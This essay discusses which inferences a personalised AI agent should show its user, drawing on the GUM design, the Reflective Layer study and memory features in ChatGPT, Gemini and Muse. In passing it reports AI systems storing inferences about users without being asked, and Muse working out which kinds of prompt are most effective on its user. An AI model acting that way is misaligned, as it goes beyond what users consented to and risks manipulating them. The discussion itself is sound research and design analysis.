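# Which inferred assumptions an AI agent should show its user for review

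## What an agent infers about its user and how it can show it

A personalised AI agent is software, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person and adjusts to them over time. People rarely spell out everything a task requires, so the agent fills the gaps by inferring what they want and how they live. Researchers and product designers disagree about which of these inferences the person should see, and which the agent should use only with the person's approval.

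Take an assistant with access to its user's mail, calendar and payment cards. The user types "book my usual kind of hotel for the Lisbon conference". That leaves open the district, the price and who is paying. The assistant searches the record and settles on five assumptions:

- The usual hotel is one near the venue, and "near the venue" means a 15-minute walk.
- The employer pays, so the company card applies.
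- The user is vegetarian, going by two past food orders.
- The user likes short replies.
- The user has separated from a partner and travels alone.

All five assumptions may be right. But if the assistant books a single room with a vegetarian breakfast, charges the company and replies with a one-line confirmation, the user can discover the assumptions only by working backwards from the booking. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse hypothetical outcome from a similar request, in which the agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday, picks scenic flights with several layovers and puts the traveller in a resort far from the meetings.

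### From the record to the conclusion

An observation is something the agent has on record that the user said or did, such as the sentence about Lisbon or a receipt for a vegetable curry. An inference is a conclusion about the user that goes beyond these observations, such as "the user is vegetarian". Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users what a model could conclude from their chat histories. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, their paper on the study, describes the path from observation to inference as two hops. The system first extracts explicit facts from the user's messages, then derives from them something the user never stated.

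In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health. A model can still make a plausible guess at all three from its general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their managers. Errors get in because most of the guess comes from that knowledge and very little from Alice. Similarly, the curry receipt shows what the user bought, but "vegetarian" follows only if the user resembles most people who order that way. The inference fails if the user was buying lunch for a colleague.

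An inference's provenance is the record of which observations it came from. If an agent infers that a user is vegetarian from two receipts, a user who can see those receipts can judge the inference in a second or two. Without the receipts, the user can't tell whether the agent misread something or made it up.

The everyday word "memory" can mean either an observation or an inference. Monteiro and colleagues reserve it for the extracted facts, while Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe an agent's memories as typically inferences stored in ordinary language. Products mix the two. In an example from OpenAI's ChatGPT help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, someone once mentioned liking Thai food, and the chatbot may take this into account when that person later asks what to have for lunch. The remark is an observation,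 but the assumption that the person would welcome Thai food that day is an inference. The term "user model" covers all the observations and inferences an agent holds about a user.

Inferences also differ in how long they last. The agent uses a transient inference for the current step or task, then drops it. It keeps a persistent inference, which can shape later tasks or conversations. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, compare the context an assistant keeps within one conversation to sticky notes, and its long-term memory to a filing cabinet. In the Lisbon case, the inferences about walking distance and the company card are transient. Those about the diet, the taste for short replies and the separation are persistent, and might affect a restaurant booking next spring or a message to a relative.

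An inference is consequential if the agent's relying on it would cause real loss or harm were it wrong. Lasting inferences are often not the consequential ones. The assumption about the company card lasts a few minutes, but if it is wrong, the user has charged a private expense to an employer. The assumption about short replies could be stored for years and cause nothing worse than an occasional follow-up question.

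Transient inferences also affect later ones. If the agent chose the Lisbon hotel based on a guess about walking distance, the user's stay there becomes part of their history. The next time the agent looks up the user's "usual kind of hotel", it treats the result of its own guess as evidence of what the user prefers.

### A user model made of sentences

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built and tested the general user model (GUM), the clearest published design for storing such conclusions. A GUM takes in almost anything that happens on a person's computer, including screenshots, notifications, files and email. One model turns the screenshots into text, and another writes "propositions" about the user, each a plain sentence with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets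 a score of 1.0, while the less certain proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4.

A GUM stores each proposition with the observations that support it, a short written rationale, and a decay score α. When the system searches its propositions, it multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2αt), where t is the proposition's age in days, so propositions with a high α soon drop out of the results. Inferences therefore fade at different rates, with no sharp line between transient and persistent ones.

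New propositions can change old ones. The system looks for stored propositions on the same subject, and a language model rewrites the old and new together with a new confidence score. In the paper's example, the GUM first inferred, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It later inferred, also at 6, that the user had messaged such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition was "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The revision raised the confidence to the maximum and changed a description of behaviour into something closer to a judgement. The system could combine two meatless lunches and a search for a vegetable market in the same way. Contradictory evidence can also lower confidence. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero stays in the store for transparency,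 but ordinary searches skip it.

To test the design, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people run a GUM over their last 200 emails and judge a sample of its propositions. On average, participants rated 76% of the propositions correct, and they rated every proposition with the top confidence score correct. Versions without the search for related propositions, or without both search and revision, were about as accurate, but the full design was better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched actual correctness more closely. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (lower is better), was 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised without searching. Most of the remaining error came from too little confidence. These results are good, but the group was small and recruited mostly from one academic institution, and some of the propositions were easy to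 get right.

Commercial systems do something similar on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that gathers information from many of a user's chats and keeps it current, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" is rewritten as a past trip once July is over. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unilaterally. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had provided.

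### What never becomes a sentence

Users can usually tell whether a stored proposition about them is true. But much of what a language model computes is not in the form of propositions. The model represents the text it is processing as activations, which are long lists of numbers, and these may contain information about the user that the model never puts into words.

Researchers look for a model's internal picture of its user with linear probes, simple classifiers that they train to predict a fact from the model's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, and treated the results as a sign that the model represents its user internally. The probes meant for reading had accuracies from 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the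 prediction with a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations, with no language model. It scored 0.98 on age, the same as the probe, and came within two points of the probes on the other attributes. The published accuracies therefore cannot establish whether the model has an internal picture of its user.

There is better evidence that models retain what a user tells them outright. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users introduced themselves with a demographic detail, and probes on a Llama model still recovered it with over 90% accuracy at the end of the conversation. For another model, OLMo, accuracy on age fell to 67%. But models may not be able to state such information when asked. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on some later layers of Llama and Gemma models mostly beat the baseline of always guessing the largest group. Kimi K2.6, a frontier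 model, mostly failed to beat that baseline when researchers asked it to name the user's group. The comparison is loose because the models differed, but it suggests that asking an agent what it believes about its user may miss things that influence its answers.

One remedy is to train a second model to interpret the first. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, and *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that a related method can accurately reveal hidden user attributes. The user would then be reviewing the second model's description, which could itself be wrong. Sampson and Bogen see the same obstacle in products that compress a person's behaviour into a string of numbers, because it is difficult even to work out which characteristics the numbers capture.

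Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is at least in words. For the Lisbon booking, it might run to several pages on room rates and tram lines, with "employer pays" mentioned only briefly in the middle. Showing the user all of it would not amount to review, so a person or part of the system first has to pick out the claim about the user and write it down.

### Four ways of showing an inference

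Surfacing an inference means making it visible to the user, and the ways of doing it differ mainly in how much they demand.

The least demanding way for an agent to show its assumptions is to keep a record that users can inspect. Shaikh and colleagues gave their assistant a page where users can read, edit, delete or add propositions, and ChatGPT has a memory summary that users can correct. Users can ignore the record until they choose to open it, but they won't catch any errors in it until then. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes the summary as a high-level view that can leave things out. In the Lisbon case, the record might list the diet. It wouldn't help with the company card, because the agent makes that assumption and spends the money before anyone would think to look.

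Users can see a note attached to an answer without looking elsewhere. ChatGPT can list, below a response, the past chats, saved memories or emails that contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Such a list shows where an assumption came from but may not state the assumption itself. Writing the assumption into the answer is often clearer. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a travel plan for Singapore opens with the constraints behind it, including a need for strong air conditioning. The Lisbon assistant could write "charged to the company card, 12 minutes' walk from the venue". The user can read that in a few seconds, but if it arrives with the confirmation, the payment has already gone through.

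A notice that the agent has stored something appears in the middle of other work and concerns the future more than the current task. OpenAI states that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory. This timing helps because the user still remembers the conversation behind the entry. But a notice that the agent has recorded the user's separation from a partner might be very unwelcome while the user is booking a hotel.

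Asking a question that blocks the work demands the most from the user. The agent could ask "Is your employer paying for Lisbon?" before spending any money, but the booking would have to wait for the reply, and someone else may take the room in the meantime. The agent keeps using an inference if the user ignores a page, a note or a notice about it, but doesn't act on it while a blocking question is unanswered.

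### The cost of hiding and the cost of showing

Users can't correct an error they don't see. One participant in the email study by Shaikh and colleagues found that the GUM had treated a phishing message as evidence of a real interest and given the resulting proposition fairly high confidence. The participant recognised the mistake at once, but the system had no comparable way to detect it, and a second phishing message might have raised its confidence. Even a correct inference can lead an agent to do something its user doesn't want. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that notices its user going to the pub after long days of meetings and starts reserving a table, even though the user is trying to drink less.

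Showing everything has drawbacks too. Every request for review takes attention from whatever the user was doing, and people who face many requests tend to start approving them unread, which is known as approval fatigue. Frazier and Joseph expect that if an agent asked after each prompt what to keep, people would abandon it or accept everything, as many do with website cookies. The burden depends heavily on volume. The entries Dash studied come to about 26 per user, few enough for a patient person to read, but a GUM that watches the screen can produce several propositions from a single observation, all day long. Some of them are unpleasant to read even when they are right. One participant said "It feels kind of weird seeing this in writing" about a proposition that was not exactly wrong.

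Four views of how much the user should review recur in research and in products. Under the first, the agent shows the user every persistent inference, and the user accepts or rejects it before the agent uses it again. Under the second, the agent keeps a readable summary of its user model, which the user can open and edit at any time but doesn't have to. Under the third, the agent interrupts the user with a question only when it expects the answer to improve its decision enough to justify the interruption. Under the fourth, the user approves what the agent is about to do, such as paying for the hotel with the company card, but doesn't need to review most of the inferences behind it.

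## The case for letting users review every lasting inference

If users reviewed every lasting inference, the Lisbon assistant would finish the booking and then, before storing anything, show the user "You are vegetarian (from two food orders)" with buttons to accept or reject it. The assistant couldn't rely on the diet again until the user answered. The same would apply to its inferences about the user's taste for short replies and the separation.

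A persistent inference is a claim about a person that may be false, and the person usually knows whether it is. The user knows whether they eat meat, and who ate the second meal. The user also bears the consequences of a mistake, such as getting the wrong dinner or having to explain a strange message to a relative. The company that runs the agent knows less about the user and is less affected by mistakes, so it is a poor choice of judge. A stored mistake also does more damage than a passing one, because the agent can rely on it for months, in tasks where the user has no reason to suspect it, and can base further inferences on it.

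At present the software makes most decisions about what to remember. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) counted 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had made 95.36% of them without a request, in line with Dash's figure. Yet around February 2026 OpenAI told users on its help page that they were "in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Dash also found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store such details unless the user asked. That figure is approximate, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Neither study's count separates inferences from plain observations, so we can't tell from them how much of what the system keeps is guesswork.

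### Scrutable user models

The idea is older than language models. By the 1990s, designers were building teaching software that kept a "learner model", a record of what each student seemed to know and prefer. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued in *Learner Control* (2001) that students should be able to examine and correct this record. She called a learner model scrutable if its owner can see both what it contains and how it reached its conclusions. Some systems of the time displayed a "skillometer", a gauge of the student's progress on each skill. Kay considered this a good first step, but it gave only limited access to the model behind it.

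Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagines a reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories for her, including one about Flipper films. Jane should be able to look up how much interest in Flipper the newspaper attributes to her and how it arrived at that value. Perhaps she once rated several of the films highly, or ordered some from an online service that passes on its data. If she had ordered them for a niece, she would see the newspaper's mistake straight away.

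Kay gives several reasons for letting users see the model a system keeps of them. People should have control over their personal information. They can also check whether the model is correct, which helps with an old complaint that adaptive systems "may infer too much from too little information". Claiming something about a user that the available evidence does not support is now often called over-inference. Kay also says that programmers are more accountable for what the model contains when they know users will read it.

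Users may fill their own models with errors, by accident or out of vanity. Kay's answer is to record where each piece of information came from, so that the system can distinguish what a student volunteered from what it inferred by watching the student solve problems. Similarly, if a user rejected the claim "often misses deadlines", an agent could stop using it but keep its record of the missed deadlines.

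However, Kay wants learners to be able to take control when they choose, not to have to approve everything. She concedes that extra control adds to their load and that many won't want it. She expects them to look at the learner model occasionally, perhaps at the end of an activity, and to go for very long periods without touching it. She singles out this model as the one component where control is essential, because it persists, holds personal information and may serve many tools. Her work therefore supports treating lasting inferences differently from passing ones, but not requiring the user's approval before using them.

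Users left to look for themselves may not look, or may struggle to find the explanation. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* (2003) describes the Sydney group's field trial of Tutor, a web-based course that adapted its pages to each student. Of the 113 students who registered, 29% explored the adaptation, and 27% of those, about nine people, checked what Tutor had included or left out. In a later test of a redesigned version, three of the five participants needed help to find a link labelled "How was this page adapted to you?" Once there, participants could mostly follow the explanation, but the user model was very simple, consisting only of the students' own answers to a questionnaire.

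Supporters of full review can read these numbers as a reason to bring inferences to the user, while sceptics can read them as a sign that few people care. We can't tell from the field trial who is right, because its data look the same for a student who never found the explanation and a student who didn't want one.

Language models have removed one obstacle that Kay worried about, unfamiliar vocabulary. A student who finds an entry for "minuend" in their learner model can't correct it without knowing what a minuend is. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) works with recommendation systems that describe each user's tastes in ordinary prose. The user can delete mistakes from the description, such as a wrongly inferred dislike of a film subgenre. *CLEAR* (2026), another recommender with a readable profile, gives the user's explicit edits precedence over its own inferences.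 Any accept-or-reject scheme needs such a rule, because the observations behind a rejected inference usually stay on record, and the system could otherwise draw the same conclusion from them again.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) reaches a related position from European data protection law. It argues that the law at the time gave people some control over what data a company collects about them but very little over what the company infers from it. The paper calls inferences "economy class" personal data. People had weaker rights to see, correct, delete or object to them than they had for other personal data, often because those rights had to be weighed against the company's trade secrets and intellectual property. The European Court of Justice had also held that data protection law was not meant to ensure that decisions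 about people are accurate.

Their remedy would require a company to explain, before using certain kinds of inference at scale, why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could contest the inference and supply further information. German rules on credit scoring, since replaced, were a partial precedent. They required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred predictions based solely on someone's address.

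The first part gives the developer work that users can't do well. The Lisbon user can say whether they are vegetarian, but the developer can measure how often, across a million users, an agent wrongly infers this from two meatless orders. Individual review would then catch the cases where a generally reliable inference is wrong about a particular user.

The proposed right is narrower than full review, though, because it covers only "high-risk" inferences, which threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. The separation would probably qualify, but the taste for short replies would not. Contesting an inference also doesn't guarantee that the company will change it, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to remain free to form their own judgements of people. That makes sense for a bank, which sometimes has to reach conclusions its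 customers dislike, but it is harder to defend for an agent that is supposed to work for the person it is judging.

They also distinguish claims that can be checked now from predictions that can't, which complicates the premise that users know best. "Jessie is a homeowner" is verifiable, and Jessie can prove it if it's wrong. Nobody, including Jade, can check today whether "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years" is true. Agents store plenty of claims that lie between these two. Dash gives the example of a memory entry recording that a user fears failure, especially over big career decisions. The user's opinion of that entry is good evidence but not conclusive, since people are sometimes wrong about their own fears. A supporter of review can still make the weaker claim that the user should decide whether the agent acts on the entry, regardless of who is right about the fear.

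### What people thought of inferences about themselves

The most direct evidence on how people react to such claims comes from Monteiro and colleagues. For their study of ChatGPT users they built the Reflective Layer, a web application that adapts the GUM design to chat histories and shows the results to the person concerned. It works as follows:

1. The user uploads an export of their ChatGPT history. The software takes up to 100 recent conversations and up to four of the user's messages from each, drawn from the beginning and the end, where people tend to state what they want and how things turned out.
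2. A small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, extracts observations and links each one to its source message.
3. A stronger model, GPT-5.1 Chat, combines the new observations with related older ones and writes inferences with confidence scores. These fall into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals.
4. The stronger model also scores each inference for sensitivity. It considers the type of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference and what harm it could do. The software then merges duplicates and resolves contradictions.

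In the paper's example, which builds on the sick-leave email, the user also says she can send some work for a client that night and mentions waking up with a fever again. The Reflective Layer infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill, with a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity of 84%. She can trace the inference back to the messages it came from.

Each of the 18 participants explored their own inferences for about 15 minutes and picked one that stood out from each category. The software added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. That made 12 per person, except for one participant who had only a single inference about relationships, for a total of 215. Participants rated each inference on five-point scales for accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise, comfort and whether it captured something meaningful. This selection favoured striking and sensitive inferences,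 so the percentages below don't describe the thousands of others that the software produced.

Most participants were more curious than upset. Their comfort with the inferences averaged 3.97 out of 5, and on a questionnaire about feelings they scored 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". One compared the tool to a journal and said it showed them patterns they had missed when reading their own chat logs. But 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2. One woman read an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and a heavy course load. It reminded her of the struggle, and she was surprised by how much she had told OpenAI.

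Surprise mattered nearly as much as intrusiveness. The 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74 for comfort, while the 82 that scored lowest on both averaged 4.82. Another 12 felt intrusive but not surprising, and these averaged 3.17. In a statistical model that included both ratings, each independently predicted lower comfort. When an inference was surprising, people objected less to its content than to how the system could have worked it out, a concern that 15 of the 18 participants raised. One participant did not dispute an inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to infer it from her chats. This is a reason to show the evidence along with the inference, and probably to show both early, since people are less likely to be shocked later by a conclusion they have already seen.

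Users can object to an inference even when it is accurate. Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but judged 23 of those not worth the system's knowing. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work may see no point in its remembering their family, as one participant complained, even if every detail is right. Another agreed with an inference about her planning habits but couldn't think why the system would need it. Participants were also uncomfortable having the system make 15 of the accurate inferences, some of which may be among those 23. One concerned gender identity, which the participant considered especially sensitive in the current political climate, and another concerned unpublished research.

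Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about them. It attached the wrong name to another participant and described a third participant's one-time request as a habit. In cases like these, the software misreads something that is really in the chat. The user can spot the mistake quickly if the source message is on screen, but a second model checking the inference against the chat might well approve it because the words do appear there.

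Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with different recipients using each inference. They were least comfortable with inferences about relationships and most comfortable with those about interests.

| Mean comfort (out of 5) | AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Third-party tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
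| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

People explained the gap in terms of consent, since they had chosen to deal with OpenAI but not with the others. The lowest scores went to tools that draft emails or schedule appointments for the user, which is much of what a personal agent does. However, each question paired one recipient with one use, so it isn't clear whether people objected to the recipient or the use. About half the participants also found third parties that act for users too abstract to tell apart from advertisers.

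### Forming, keeping and sharing an inference

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that users need different controls for when a system forms, keeps, and shares an inference, because someone may be happy for the system to form an inference but not to keep or share it.

The system would show the user each new inference and the evidence behind it, and the user would accept or reject the inference before the system used it in later conversations. The reasoning is that people don't write prompts to describe themselves. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business, and the software recorded an interest in acting. Participants generally resisted having task material turned into lasting facts about them, even though they had typed or pasted it in themselves.

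While the system keeps an inference, the user could correct or withdraw it if it is false. If it is true but private, they could restrict it so that the system keeps it without passing it on. If it applied only to a particular task or moment, they could let it expire. One participant objected to the system treating something she had mentioned once as "a large core memory".

The user would approve the recipient and purpose before the system shares an inference. In the Lisbon case, the user might change "vegetarian" to "vegetarian at lunch", let the assistant remember the separation but never mention it to a hotel, and readily accept the short replies. A single on/off switch for all memory wouldn't allow these separate choices.

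They also argue that such controls could make an assistant more useful as well as more private. Many of the inferences that bothered people were wrong or treated something temporary as permanent, and an assistant that relied on them would presumably give worse answers. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, since nobody compared an assistant's answers before and after a user edited its inferences. Some of the 23 accurate but unwanted inferences might also have helped in ways the participants didn't foresee.

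### Does this justify reviewing everything?

The study had only 18 participants, and they were unusual. All lived in the United States, they were younger than the general population, 15 used language models daily, and they rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average. The inferences came from a research tool, and ChatGPT's own system might not form or keep the same ones.

More importantly, no one in the study tried the system it recommends. Each participant rated 12 inferences in a paid session held for that purpose, rather than accepting or rejecting them while booking a hotel. The results show that people have good reasons to object to some inferences, but not that they would catch those inferences if they had to approve all of them.

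Comfort is also an uncertain guide to what is acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that a practice can become normal without becoming justified. For example, one participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues regarded the platform's inferences as a violation of personal boundaries but felt comfortable anyway, having in effect dropped the objection in return for help with emails.

The ratings partly support critics of universal review. Even in a selection that favoured sensitive inferences, people found 82 of the 215 neither intrusive nor surprising and were almost entirely comfortable with them. Asking about each of those would have gained little. The best reply is that the software could not reliably identify those 82. Its sensitivity score doesn't show whether it has misread a pasted job advert, and whether an inference surprises someone depends on what that person expected.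 Sorting by category doesn't solve the problem either, because ratings varied so much within each category that blanket restrictions would block many inferences people didn't mind. The case for reviewing every lasting inference, rather than only some, therefore depends heavily on how badly an agent would choose which ones to show.

Users would have a lot to review. The Reflective Layer generated 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages, or about 411 per person, and it processed only a small part of each heavy user's history. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing inferences prompt by prompt takes effort, and that standing preferences would take less but lose the context that made people's judgements sensible. They do not settle how to balance the two. For third-party agents, they accept that asking permission for every action may place an "untenable burden" on users.

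A user who patiently reviews every lasting inference could still end up charging a private trip to their employer, because the assumption about the company card is short-lived and a rule about lasting inferences doesn't cover it.

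## The case for an editable summary

An agent could instead use its inferences immediately and give the user a page for correcting them. The Lisbon assistant would store "vegetarian" without asking, use it for the next booking and list it in its settings. The user could fix the mistake there, and would benefit from the assistant's correct inferences even without opening the page. The main consumer assistants work roughly like this.

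The main advantage of an editable summary is that people benefit from the agent's inferences at once and review them only when they choose to. If the user has to approve each inference first, even a correct one goes unused until they do. At five seconds each, the 411 or so inferences per person that Monteiro and colleagues' software produced would take over half an hour to approve. A one-page summary takes a minute or two to read, and the user can do that later. Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, has a similar concern about permissions. He said in The Indian Express' *‘User should always be in control’* that an agent that asks too frequently "can feel annoying".

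Approval also goes out of date. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, originally a Wall Street Journal article, describes someone who tells a chatbot they are training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never mentions it. Every meal plan afterwards suits a much more active person. The user would have approved "training for a marathon" at the time, so asking at the start wouldn't have helped. Any system that keeps inferences for months needs a way to revise them later, even if it asks first.

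Errors that are corrected later do damage until someone finds them. An editable summary can only help the user find them sooner. It doesn't change how often the agent relies on an error in the meantime or how much harm each use causes. So the approach works best when mistakes do little harm and either show up in the agent's answers or sit on a page the user reads fairly often.

### From a list to a digest in ChatGPT

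ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as the user telling it to remember a trip. The cue can't always have been a request, because Dash found that the system had created many entries unilaterally. In April 2025 OpenAI supplemented the list with the first version of dreaming, the background process that draws on many past chats. OpenAI didn't consider dreaming good enough to work alone until the June 2026 version. It says it moved away from the list because saved memories go stale and because people reveal useful things in passing without asking a chatbot to remember them.

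In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, someone asks what they need to buy for automatic flash exposure on their underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recalls the camera, the waterproof housing and two models of flash, names a part to buy, and warns that probably no single part will work with both models. The user hasn't had to approve anything, and because the reply lists the equipment near the top, they could easily spot a wrong model number.

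Other assumptions are harder to check. OpenAI introduces the traveller in its Singapore demonstration as someone who prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. ChatGPT then steers the traveller away from the city's food halls on the first night because "you dislike cramped solo seating". Readers can't tell from the reply whether the traveller said so in an earlier chat or ChatGPT inferred this more specific dislike from a preference for quiet.

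OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on three abilities: carrying facts forward, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. It reports better recall and a substantial improvement in handling time. These are the company's own tests, and as it describes them, ChatGPT scores well by using what it knows about the user. They don't measure whether ChatGPT has inferred more about the user than the chats support, which is the most important error for a summary to expose.

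Users can look for such errors in the memory summary. They can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or give instructions about which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. They can also ask the chatbot for more detail on any part. But OpenAI says a detail may be missing because it matters less than others, comes from a source that ChatGPT doesn't list separately, or is "unsuitable for the summary", a phrase it doesn't explain on its help page. Even if users find no errors in the summary, the memory behind it may still contain some. It is also difficult to establish whether a displayed summary matches what an agent actually relies on.

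Sources, the list that can appear under a reply, partly makes up for this by showing where information came from just after ChatGPT has used it, when the user is most likely to want to know. A user who gets an odd answer can open the chat or email behind it, mark that source as not relevant, or delete the chat. But the list can be incomplete, so a bad assumption may have shaped the reply even if nothing listed looks wrong.

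Some users preferred the old arrangement. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune objected that a summary is an interpretation and can't preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as entries that users write and delete one by one. Another user had stored rules for how ChatGPT should edit drafts and when it should ask questions, and found that the summary merged many separate controls into one "lossy" text. A third feared that the summary would reduce detailed notes on medication to a line about insomnia and sleeping pills. A forum representative replied that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories. Where the option is available, OpenAI lets users switch back to what it calls the legacy list.

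These complaints come from a few heavy users, and most people probably don't use memory as a configuration file. Still, the complaints point to a drawback of summarising. Users can keep or remove each claim on a list separately, but a digest can blend a dozen remarks into one sentence. If that sentence seems slightly wrong, the user has to work out which part is wrong and hope the correction also reaches whatever stored information the sentence is based on.

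### Gemini and Claude

Google's version looks more like a document. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a bulleted list that Gemini, Google's assistant, generates when the user opens the Memory summary in its settings. Gemini sorts the entries into categories such as personal data, career and interests. The user can rewrite or delete any line, or ask Gemini in ordinary language to make the change. Gemini also keeps a dated history of changes, so the user can see when an entry appeared or undo a careless edit by hand.

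At the time of Engadget's article, Google offered the summary only to people in the United States with a paid plan. The design protects users only by letting them look at the summary. If an assistant personalises its answers for people who can't see such a summary, they still face the risk of errors and have fewer ways to find them.

Eric Hal Schwartz found a mistake when he tried the feature for TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*. Gemini had confused some of his actual interests with tests he had run on the chatbot, much as Monteiro and colleagues' software misread a pasted job description. The summary worked here, because Schwartz recognised the error as soon as he read it and could have corrected it in a sentence. But he was reading it to write a review, and most people have no comparable reason to open a settings page. Few of the students in the Sydney trial of Tutor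 looked at what the course had changed for them.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, similarly lets users review and delete its memories in the settings, according to the Hindustan Times article. The article adds that all the major assistants let people turn memory off entirely. It also says that many users don't know about such controls or never check them, though it gives no figure.

### Hiding, correcting and deleting

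A user may dislike an entry on one of these pages because it is false, because it is true but painful to be reminded of, or because they don't want the company to have it at all. The products offer different controls for each case, and the labels don't always make the difference obvious.

| What the user does | What changes | What may remain | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides an item | The assistant refers to it less | The original source, and possibly an effect on answers | The item is true but unwelcome in conversation |
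| Corrects it | The assistant has the user's version to work from | The chat, email or photo that caused the error | The item is false or out of date |
| Deletes the entry | The assistant loses that entry | The original source, from which it may draw the same inference again | The item is private, and the user also deletes the source |

ChatGPT users can hide information by choosing "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to it but doesn't delete the original source. Google has a similar feature that blocks specific information from resurfacing in conversation while leaving personalisation on.

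An assistant can also stop mentioning an assumption but keep using it. If the Lisbon user hides the separation, the assistant might stop writing about it and still book a single room, which could be exactly what the user wants. But if the user hides "vegetarian", which is false, the assistant might keep ordering the vegetarian breakfast without announcing it, and the user would lose the clue that something was wrong. OpenAI's help page also suggests a stronger instruction, telling ChatGPT not to use the information, but it groups this with "Don't mention this again" under one heading, so a user could easily choose the weaker one by mistake.

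To fully remove something that ChatGPT has saved as a memory, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any other copies in the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat can leave the saved memory in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Users can delete every copy they control only if they know where the information came from, so they need provenance to delete an inference as well as to judge it.

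Gemini also keeps the source conversation when a user removes a line from the Memory summary, TechRadar notes, and the user has to delete that conversation in a different menu. Turning memory off stops Gemini from adding facts but doesn't delete the old ones. ChatGPT also keeps past chats when a user turns memory off, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

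Temporary chats avoid most of this by keeping the information out of memory. In ChatGPT, they neither create nor update memories, and the user can choose at the start whether a temporary chat may draw on existing ones. But the user has to know beforehand that a topic is sensitive. People often don't, because what bothers them may be a conclusion the system draws months later from several harmless remarks.

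### Muse's open files

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and make purchases. The Week's *Muse* puts the agent's downloads in the United States and Canada at 11 million. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that the agent will make suggestions unprompted and act on details that a person mentioned only once. This is convenient when the detail is a friend's nut allergy, but it can also turn a passing remark into a lasting assumption.

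Muse infers more than tastes. In October 2026, TIME reported that the agent updates a profile of its user every hour from the chats, messages and emails it has read, and analyses the day's conversations each night. According to Business Today, TIME found that Muse can infer goals the user has never stated and work out which kinds of prompt are most effective on them. One internal example is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm.

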